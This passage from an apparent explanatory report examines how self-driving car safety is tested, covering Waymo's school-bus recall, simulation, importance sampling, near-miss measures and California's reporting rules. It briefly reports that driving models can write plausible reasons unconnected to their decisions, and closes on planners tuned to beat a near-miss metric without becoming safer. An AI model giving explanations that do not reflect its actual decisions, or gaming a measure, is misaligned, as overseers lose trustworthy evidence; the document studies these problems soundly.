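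A better test is to hide part of the scene and see whether the decision changes. Researchers also need to hide something irrelevant for comparison, since any alteration may disturb the model. In Oh and Lee's experiment with accident videos, hiding the background affected one model as much as hiding the cause of the accident. If that model's explanation had given the cause as the reason for braking, the explanation would have been poor evidence of what drove the decision.

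Training some of those models to write about the cause did not make them more selective about when to brake. So a model can learn to write sensible reasons without basing its decisions on them.

Researchers can test whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its planned path by editing the reasoning. If they change "pedestrian ahead" to "road clear" and the path stays the same, the sentence had little influence on it. If the path changes, the sentence influenced it, though the model may have left other influences out of its reasoning.

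Such a test would help to interpret SimLingo's commentary in Gerstenecker and colleagues' simulations. When the model was driving into pedestrians, its commentary often described a car or cyclist. The model may have mistaken the pedestrians for something else, in which case the commentary was a useful clue, or the commentary may have had little to do with the driving. Investigators can still get ideas from written reasons, but they need to test those ideas.

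### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo traced its school-bus violations to an interaction between an existing feature and a software update. According to its recall filing with NHTSA, the software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

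The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo found the fault in October while studying a rise in violations, and on October 30 it decided to issue a fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the fix between November 5 and November 17, the remedy date. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. With the fix, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way.

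There were early signs that this fault was not the only cause. A rise in violations implies there had been some before. A week after the remedy date, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pickup and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had documented 19 violations by then, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault in its filing. In January 2026, Austin was still asking Waymo to stop, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, Education Week reported.

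A violation in Austin on January 12, 2026, had a different cause, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November fix could not have prevented the worker's mistake, although better perception might have made the question unnecessary.

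On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

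Waymo responded that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Both statements could be true. NHTSA keeps its total counts confidential, and the period after the remedy was much longer than the roughly two months when the faulty release was in wide use. Suppose the cars had 12 violations in those two months and 18 in the next nine months of school. Then 60 percent would have come after the remedy, even though the rate had fallen from six a month to two. NHTSA's statement is good evidence that the remedy did not end the violations, but it doesn't show whether they became rarer.

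Waymo's claim of a clean record since March, if accurate, is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in its filing came within about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November would have produced more than 30. But a citation depends on someone recording and reporting the violation. The first known case of the fault, which Waymo's own monitoring found, led to no citation. The record also reflects every change Waymo had made by then, so it can't show that the November remedy was enough.

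### Confirming that a repair works

Engineers usually start to check a repair with a regression test, which reruns situations the software has failed or passed before. Cruise claimed this kind of result when it said that its repaired car would have stayed still on October 2. That result covers only one collision, and the software might still make the old mistake in a slightly different one.

Confirming a repair on the road is much slower because the failure was rare. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from the same fault could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the failure-free bound of 3/p, it would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence to show that the new software did better. At the time of the crash, its cars had driven a little over five million miles.

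Cars meet school buses often enough to make a repair easier to test. If a car illegally passed one bus in 1,000, then 3,000 encounters without a violation would be enough to show that a repair had lowered the rate. Showing a tenfold reduction would take 30,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the violation rate. But the software keeps changing while the encounters accumulate, and one update may not fix a problem, as when Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes.

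After a repair, a self-driving car can pass its regression tests and still fail in variants of the scene where it first failed. A school bus may be ahead of the car, coming toward it or on a cross street, and its stop arm may be opening, fully out or closing. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, a car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus and turned left around it, close to children who were getting off. A repair that works when the car is waiting behind a bus may not work in that situation.

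Suppose engineers replay 12 recorded violations and the new software handles all of them. If the 12 were a random sample of such scenes that the engineers had never used, they could be 95 percent confident only that the software fails in no more than 22 percent of such scenes. The evidence is even weaker if they designed the repair around those 12 recordings. They can get better evidence by setting some recordings aside until the repair is finished, and by varying the position of the bus, the timing of its signals and the traffic around it.

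Engineers also need to repeat these tests for later releases, even those that seem unrelated to school buses. The August 2025 release changed Waymo's prediction method, but the fault appeared in an older feature that had not caused it before. Testing only the accuracy of the new predictions could have missed the fault.

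## Can simulation and scenario tests replace road miles?

In simulation, a company can put a new release through thousands of school-bus encounters overnight without endangering anyone, then repeat the same encounters with the next release. Road testing can't do this, and each new release starts with no road miles. In the formula R = Σ w(s) × r(s), simulation can estimate r(s), the chance that this version of the car crashes in scenario s. Data from real roads are still needed to estimate w(s), how often each scenario occurs, and to check that simulated cars, people and sensors behave like real ones.

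### From a sentence to a test

A scenario usually starts as a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in". Engineers then decide which quantities can vary and over what ranges, and pick one value for each. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a cut-in to two numbers: the gap between the cars when the other car starts to move sideways, and the difference in their speeds. The other car then changes lanes at a constant speed whatever the car under test does, so the two numbers determine the whole test.

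The ranges come from recorded traffic. For *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset. They graded each combination of gap and speed by how hard the car under test would have to brake. In the simplest case, a car that closes on another at speed v across a gap d needs a steady deceleration of

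a = v² / (2d)

At a closing speed of 5 meters per second (11 mph), the grades work out as follows.

| Gap | Braking needed | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.25 m/s² | Low |
| 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | Medium |
| 2.5 m | 5 m/s² | High |
| 1.5 m | 8.3 m/s² | Impossible to avoid by braking |

Liu and colleagues left out the impossible cases and those that need almost no braking. They drew 36 cases from the rest, sampling more densely where the risk was high, and ran each one three times.

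Thirty-six passes support a claim about other cut-ins only if a car that passes one case also passes similar ones. The method assumes this by counting each pass for a range of similar cases, smaller where the risk is higher, and setting the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. The two numbers also leave out the weather, the size of the other vehicle and any vehicle close behind.

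### Why a pass rate is not a crash rate

Suppose a test suite has 100 ordinary cut-ins and 100 severe ones. Car A fails ten severe cases, for a pass rate of 95 percent. Car B fails one ordinary case, for a pass rate of 99.5 percent. Suppose also that on the road, ordinary cut-ins happen once every 100 miles and severe ones once every 100,000. If the suite measured each car's failure rates correctly, car A would crash once per million miles and car B would crash 100 times.

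A test suite can also omit whole kinds of situations. Before its driverless service began, Waymo checked its scenario database against what had happened in test drives. In their study of collision-avoidance testing, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which a test driver had taken over and Waymo's car was responding to someone else's action. The database did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent, so Waymo added new scenarios. The share missing in the next review matters more. A drop to 2 percent would suggest that the database was nearly complete for those roads, while another 25 percent would suggest that many rare situations were still missing.

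Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure how closely a suite's mix of conditions matches the road's. They sort scenarios into categories and calculate

D = ½ × Σ |suite share − road share|

D is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With only two categories, rain and dry, D is 0.2 if rain makes up 30 percent of a suite but 10 percent of driving. Nobody knows exactly how much of driving falls into each category, so the method combines prior beliefs about those shares with observed counts and gives D as a range. A wide range means the company should collect more road data.

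The paper's worked example has 1,600 invented scenarios in 32 categories, with night, bad weather and other hard conditions deliberately overrepresented. The reported D is between 0.001 and 0.005, which would make the suite almost perfectly representative of real driving. That is hard to believe of a suite designed to differ from it. D is about 0.11 when calculated directly from the frequencies and multipliers listed in the paper. The reported values also grow almost exactly in proportion to the weight on the prior beliefs, which is what would happen if the suite's own counts had been used in place of road data. In that case, the example mostly compares the suite with itself. The measure is still useful, but only with road counts collected separately.

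### Testing dangerous cases more often

A suite can contain far too many dangerous cases and still give the right crash rate, provided each result gets the right weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of case x on the road and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. After n tests,

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × C(xᵢ)

where C is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not. A case that the tester draws 5,000 times too often counts for one five-thousandth as much.

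Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is severe, and the car crashes in 10 percent of severe cut-ins and in no others. The true rate is then one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. A tester who samples cut-ins as often as they occur on the road would need about 10 million simulations to see 100 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within about 20 percent. If the tester instead makes half the cases severe, each severe case is weighted by its frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the tests, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. About 1,000 of 2,000 tests would then be severe and about 100 would end in a crash, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as the first and needs only a five-thousandth as many tests.

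The estimated crash rate depends directly on p, which comes from a model of traffic. If severe cut-ins make up 3 in 10,000 rather than the model's 1 in 10,000, the car crashes three times as often as estimated, and running more tests only narrows the margin of error around the wrong rate. Researchers call the estimator unbiased, but this means only that it is right on average for the traffic in the model.

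Estimating p accurately for rare cases takes a lot of data. Among 11,701 recorded cut-ins, a kind that makes up one in 10,000 would appear about once. If it appeared exactly once, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true frequency would run from about 1 in 460,000 to 1 in 2,000. Importance sampling therefore moves part of the problem of rare events from the crash record to the traffic data. This still saves a lot of effort, because anyone can record human traffic without putting a driverless car on the road, and the same recordings can be reused for every later release.

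The tester can also be wrong about which cut-ins are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary cut-in in 100,000, perhaps because of a perception fault, and this doubles its true crash rate. The 1,000 ordinary cases in the test have only a 1 percent chance of including such a crash, so the estimate will usually leave out half the risk. If the test did include one, its weight of 2 would make the estimate about 50 times too high.

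### Training traffic to be dangerous

Whole drives are harder to weight than single cut-ins because the weights of the individual moves multiply. If a tester makes 30 moves by other cars twice as likely as they are in real traffic, a run containing all 30 has a weight of about one in a billion. A few runs with large weights then dominate the estimate, which varies widely from one batch of tests to the next.

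*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names the underlying problem. Driving involves so many variables, and dangerous events are so rare, that most data contain almost no information about danger. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a batch of 1,000 moments has a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. The curse affects both training and testing, and it worsens as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer failures to learn from. It differs from the long-tail problem because even a single kind of hazard is hard to learn about if it is rare enough.

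Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tackled it by training the simulated traffic. At each moment, their software identifies the nearby car that poses the greatest threat, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a dangerous move. The other cars drive as people do in recordings. Altering so few moves keeps the spread of the weights small. The network learns by trial and error and gets a higher reward when its choices make the weighted estimate less variable. The training data is "dense" because the researchers removed every moment when no crash was near, more than 99 percent of the total, so that the few informative moments were not lost among the rest.

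The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Setting | With ordinary traffic | With trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| A roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
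| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car ran open-source driving software and reacted to virtual traffic. The figures of 25 million and 21 million must be calculations, since nobody could have run that many track tests.

For the first setting, Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed. This is strong evidence that the shortcut matches the long simulation. Whether the results hold on real roads depends on the traffic model, which covered other vehicles and the shape of the road but not weather. The speed-up excludes the work of collecting the driving data and training the network.

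### Searching for failures

Engineers who want to fix a self-driving car need examples of its failures more than they need its failure rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for these examples with a learning algorithm that controls the car's surroundings. The algorithm receives a reward when the car fails and usually a penalty when the surroundings behave in ways that are too unlikely.

Feng and colleagues ran a similar search, in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned points only for a crash. In one result, three cars boxed in the car under test and caused a collision. In another, a car cut in and made the car under test brake, which let a second car move across 2.8 seconds later and hit it.

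Crashes found by a search algorithm can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because the algorithm deliberately searches for them. Fifty crashes could all be versions of an event that happens once in a billion miles. Finding no crashes is also weak evidence of safety, since the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places. Some crashes will be impossible for any driver to avoid, and engineers have to separate these from real faults before they change anything.

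### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Reconstructing real crashes avoids one of these difficulties, because the scenarios are known to be possible. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. Waymo was running a driverless taxi service in Chandler by the time of the study.

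In 52 of the simulations, the software replaced the driver who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and none of these ended in a collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided the collision in 82 percent of these and made it less severe in 10 percent. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the outcome was much the same as in the original crash.

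The perfect score in the first group is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a car that stops at red lights avoids every crash that began with its own driver running one. The second group is a harder test, but Scanlon and colleagues ran each case only once, from reconstructions based on police data, and a slightly different speed or angle might have changed some results. They also caution that a self-driving fleet may have crashes unlike those of human drivers. A database of human crashes is unlikely to include, for example, a car that drives between the cones into a closed lane.

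Police reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, so beating them is a modest standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) set a stricter one by modeling a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. They call the model NIEON and state that no such consistent driver exists. Its response time varies with the situation. In 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes that required urgent action, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The software removed 93 percent of the serious-injury risk, compared with 84 percent for the model.

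A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to establish which is better. But the result suggests that Waymo's software responds at least roughly as well as an attentive person, a conclusion the Chandler study alone could not support.

The comparison covers only the emergency, because the model driver starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software had already chosen. If the software approaches too fast, the model does too, so the test could not show whether 17 mph was too fast beside the school in Santa Monica. Kusano and colleagues describe one release that braked earlier in some scenarios, slowing where the previous release would have passed. This caused more simulated collisions. The increase relative to the model driver was only one collision, because the change also altered when the model began to react.

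### An outside test of open-source software

Waymo's employees ran these simulations on software that outsiders cannot test. The two-part assessment by Liu and colleagues, from October 2026, is meant for independent testers who know nothing about how the car works inside. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use, and acknowledge that the software may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

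The first part resembles a driving test, with 783 cases in 14 situations. A system fails a situation if it has a collision in any run. Autoware passed six of the 14. The table gives five of the results.

| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
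| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

The pass mark doesn't show whether a car handles a situation nearly every time or only rarely. The percentages also aren't crash rates for the road, because high-risk situations make up a larger share of the test cases than of real driving.

The second part estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, among traffic that made dangerous moves more often than real drivers do. After weighting the results to correct for the extra danger, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. They gave the software the exact position of every object, so the estimate leaves out perception errors.

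The laps also exposed faults that the fixed cases had missed. At one small roundabout, the software tried to steer around an entering car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The competency test rests on the assumption that such failures don't occur, because it counts one pass as a pass for all similar cases. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The software also ignored traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements, so it stopped in the middle of an intersection to let through a car that was facing a red light.

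The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The simulated drivers crash because they sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and the method adjusts how often each kind of error happens until the mix of crash types fits real statistics. The close match therefore shows mainly that the adjustment worked. A better check would be to predict the crash rate of a city whose data weren't used in the adjustment.

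This hardly matters for Autoware, because no plausible error in the simulated traffic would account for a thousandfold difference. But a twofold error could decide whether a robotaxi passes if it is close to human drivers in safety.

### How real is the simulation?

Other road users are difficult to simulate because they respond to the car. The easiest method is to replay a recording, but recorded drivers can't react to anything new. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this problem in Waymo's "what if" simulations, which estimate what a car would have done if a test driver had not taken over. If the simulated car brakes harder than the test driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo simulates that driver's response too.

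Simulated drivers who react to the self-driving car need realistic faults. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning-based Stochastic Driving Model for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, warn that if other cars always respond in the same way, the self-driving software can pass by memorizing the scenarios. For each of 66 people, they trained a model of how that person follows another car on a highway. For 60 of them, that model predicted the driver's behavior better than a single model trained on everyone. A simulator with only average drivers would leave out the people who habitually follow too closely.

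Models that generate crashes can instead make a self-driving car look less safe than it is. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. In crashes from two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other car mostly keeps accelerating. A self-driving car tested against such traffic may fail in cases where a real driver would have helped avoid the crash. The study's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking more closely.

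Errors in how a simulator models vehicle motion are easier to measure. Liu and colleagues assume that a car on a dry road can brake at up to 7.06 m/s². At that rate, a car going 30 mph stops in about 13 meters. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it is still going about 16 mph after 13 meters. A company can find the right braking figure for its simulator with a few track tests, but the simulator also needs data on which parts of the road are wet.

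The largest gap in the studies above that estimate crash rates is that they don't simulate sensors. Software that receives the exact positions of other road users cannot mistake a pedestrian for a bicycle, so such a simulation would have missed much of what went wrong in Tempe. To include these errors, a simulator has to generate the data that the cameras, radar and lidar would have recorded.

Learned world models are neural networks trained on recordings to generate what happens next, often as video, in response to what the car does. They could turn one recorded street into many variants, with different weather or an added pedestrian. Liu and colleagues name NVIDIA's Cosmos as a possible addition to their test and think world models could also help simulate how people drive over long periods, but they say much work remains. If a model generates snow that looks right to a person but returns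 too much or too little light to a lidar, the test will measure the wrong failure rate. A model trained on recordings also can't give a reliable frequency for events that the recordings barely contain.

### Checking simulation against the track and the road

Track tests can check parts of a simulator. Liu and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware around Mcity while it reacted to virtual traffic, and saw a variety of crashes that they describe as consistent with the simulation. They did not publish a crash rate for the track laps. Using a real car tested the simulation of steering and braking, but the traffic was still simulated and the software received exact positions. The team also tested a Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system, version 12.5.5, against a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases, but a system that fails one such case in ten would have a 35 percent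 chance of doing the same.

The most useful check would be for a company to publish the injury-crash rate that its simulator predicts before a release goes into service, and then compare it with what happens. Waymo already has the means to do this, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes large-scale simulated deployments that measure the overall performance of its software. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, a release in service for four weeks would have around ten injury crashes. A count of ten is consistent with an expected number between about 5 and 18, so one release would reveal a forecast that was wrong by more than about a factor of two. Combining several releases would reveal smaller errors, but deaths are too rare to check a forecast of them in the same way.

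Road driving also reveals hazards that nobody thought to simulate. Once engineers know that coned-off freeway lanes are a problem, they can simulate them as often as they like with different cones, lighting and workers, but they cannot simulate a hazard they have neither recorded nor imagined. They also cannot know in advance how pedestrians will behave after years of living with robotaxis, because any model of those pedestrians has to be based on people who have not yet had that experience.

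## Can near-misses and takeovers stand in for crashes?

At Waymo's pace, a software release in service for four weeks has around ten injury crashes, too few to show whether it is somewhat safer or more dangerous than the last one. If the next release were 20 percent worse, it would have about twelve, a difference that chance could easily produce. Near misses and hard braking are much more common. Suppose a fleet has 100 of them for every injury crash. The same 20 percent change would then raise the count from 1,000 to 1,200. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 90, so the company would notice within a month.

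Near misses also give this information before anyone is hurt, whereas even an insurance claim usually requires a collision. But near misses are useful only if they rise and fall with crashes.

### Measuring how close an encounter came

The most common near-miss measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. It is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions, cites evidence that the measure works less well above about two seconds, probably because people have time to react.

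Equal times to collision can hide very different dangers, as the braking needed to avoid contact shows.

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 s | 0.25 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 30 m/s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |

The first case could be a car creeping forward in a parking lot, while the last is close to the limit of what a car can do on a dry road.

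Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, so it suits paths that cross. If a car reaches a spot 1.5 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. It can be calculated without predicting where anyone is going. But if the car brakes violently and then waits for the pedestrian to cross, the time is long and the encounter looks safe.

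Hard braking is the easiest to record because it needs only the car's speed. It misses close encounters in which nobody braked.

### Does hard braking go with crashes?

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) cite two conditions for a substitute for crashes: it should have similar causes to crashes and correlate strongly with them. They tested the correlation on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia, using braking data from Google's Android Auto and ten years of crash records. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. At one California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years, the rate of hard braking was over 70 times the state's freeway average.

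Road segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates in both Virginia and California. The link was statistically significant in both states but much stronger in Virginia. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate was associated with about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia but only about 1 percent more in California. A company that used the Virginia figure to predict crashes in California would greatly overestimate how much they increase with hard braking. The data also describe human drivers, and a robotaxi may brake hard for different reasons.

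### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a crash rate without any crashes. It is a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to estimate the chance of still larger ones. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the first concrete model that applied it to traffic. A common version has five steps:

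1. Record the lowest time to collision in each encounter and reverse its sign, so that −0.5 is worse than −2 and 0 means contact.
2. Choose a threshold u, such as −1.5, and keep only the encounters that are worse.
3. Fit a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they pass the threshold. Its scale, σ, describes how spread out they are, and its shape, ξ, describes how quickly the tail thins out.
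4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that one of these encounters reaches 0.
5. Multiply that chance by the number of such encounters in a year.

The chance in the fourth step is

R = (1 + ξ(0 − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

With u = −1.5, σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, R is 0.25^5, or about one in 1,000. A junction with 10,000 such encounters a year would then have about ten crashes a year. If ξ is −0.25, R falls to about one in 65,000, and the forecast falls to one crash every six or seven years. At −0.27, the formula gives a crash probability of zero. A small error in ξ, the shape of the tail, can change the forecast this much because the data contain near misses but no crashes.

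The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. Suppose most near misses happen because a car brakes slightly late, but most crashes happen because a car never detects a pedestrian. Measuring late braking more precisely would not show how often detection fails. Driving conditions also have to stay similar, since a curve fitted to data from dry afternoons may not hold on wet nights.

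### Checking the forecasts against real crashes

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested such forecasts at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. Police recorded 17 crashes between vehicles there from 2021 to 2023. The near misses came from simulated traffic, driven by a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real driving. Each junction was simulated five times, for an hour of traffic each time.

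Fitting a curve to each hour separately and averaging the forecasts gave a result within the 95 percent interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year. Pooling the five hours reduced the average error to 0.56, but only three of the five forecasts fell within the interval.

These results are less impressive than they look. The junctions averaged 1.13 crashes a year, and the error was about half that. The intervals were also so wide that a forecast of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would have fallen inside all five, with an average error of 0.65. The method did correctly identify the junction with the most crashes without using local crash data.

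The arithmetic is also doubtful. The last step of the printed formula multiplies the chance of a crash per near miss by the number of observation periods in a year, instead of the number of near misses. Each period must have contained many near misses for the researchers to fit a curve, so correcting this would make the forecasts much higher. The formula also treats every hour of the year like the weekday morning peak. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

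Such forecasts can be too high where pedestrians and vehicles routinely pass close to each other. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) counted about 141,000 conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles at nine junctions in Dhaka, Bangladesh, each filmed for two hours. Police had recorded only 36 daytime crashes there over five years, fewer than the standard formula predicted. Pedestrians in Dhaka routinely cross through gaps of two seconds or less, so a short gap there is a much weaker sign of danger. Subtracting the usual level of risk brought the prediction closer to the police count, but the size of this correction depended on a confidence level the researchers chose, so the closer match is not an independent test.

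The same gap can also be riskier for a human driver than for a robotaxi, which might measure distance more precisely and react faster. Comparing their near-miss rates therefore cannot show which crashes less.

Self-driving cars can also record near misses between other road users. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work that applied extreme value theory to such recordings from main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The resulting estimates show how dangerous the roads are, which could help a company plan its routes, but they don't measure how well the company's own cars drive.

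### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For years, the most widely available data on self-driving cars were counts of disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software. California required companies to report them annually from 2014. The last annual release covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), in which the agency warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

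Disengagement counts depend partly on when a company tells its drivers to take over. Suppose two companies test identical software on identical roads, and in 100,000 miles the software makes ten dangerous mistakes and 200 strange but harmless ones for each company. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, so it has 210 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until a collision is likely, so it has ten. The first company's testing is safer, but its disengagement rate makes it look 21 times worse.

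A company can also lower its takeover count by testing on quiet streets. Companies had to report takeovers that followed a failure of the technology or that safety required, so the count also depends on judgments about what safety required. The reports left out commercial service, where Waymo does most of its driving.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted industry comments that many disengagements are routine or discretionary. It dropped disengagement reports in rules adopted on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes what companies must report instead.

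| Report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A driver takes over because a fault stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
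| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |

Companies must also send the state their federal crash reports. The new duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, and most of the reports are monthly.

The new definition of a failure is narrower but still leaves room for judgment. But companies must now report failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't omit one just because their simulator predicted no crash.

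The braking reports may be the most useful. According to the California DMV's adopted text, each must give the distance to the object that triggered the braking and the closing speed, so the agency can calculate the time to collision. Each must also list the type of object the system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one option, which could reveal braking for things that weren't there. But the rule excludes streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where many encounters with pedestrians happen. It also excludes commercial service, so the public will not get these data for most of Waymo's driving.

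### Traffic violations and calls for help

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Violations can reveal a fault that has not yet caused a crash, as Waymo's school-bus citations did. But the number of notices, like the number of citations, depends on how closely the cars are watched, so it doesn't give a violation rate.

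A robotaxi's requests for remote help could be another early signal. If requests at roadworks doubled after a new software release, engineers would know to check how the cars handle roadworks. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

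Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to a company statement quoted by Human Progress. That is too few for one person to drive each car continuously, and Waymo says in *Advice, not control* that its agents only answer requests from the cars. But the number of agents reveals little about how many requests the cars make. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or nearly three per car, though the real number could be far lower.

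Even a known request rate would be hard to interpret. A fall could mean that the software can now handle more situations, or that it has become overconfident and no longer makes requests when it should. To tell which, engineers would have to check a sample of the situations in which the car made no request.

### When the software is tuned to the measure

Near-miss measures become less informative once developers use them as targets. For example, *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, uses cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 second to sort encounters into unsafe, near-miss and safe. A developer could tune a planner so that encounters that used to reach 0.9 seconds no longer fall below 1.1 seconds. Those near misses would disappear from the score, but the car might crash just as often, because the tuning would not prevent crashes caused by missed detections.

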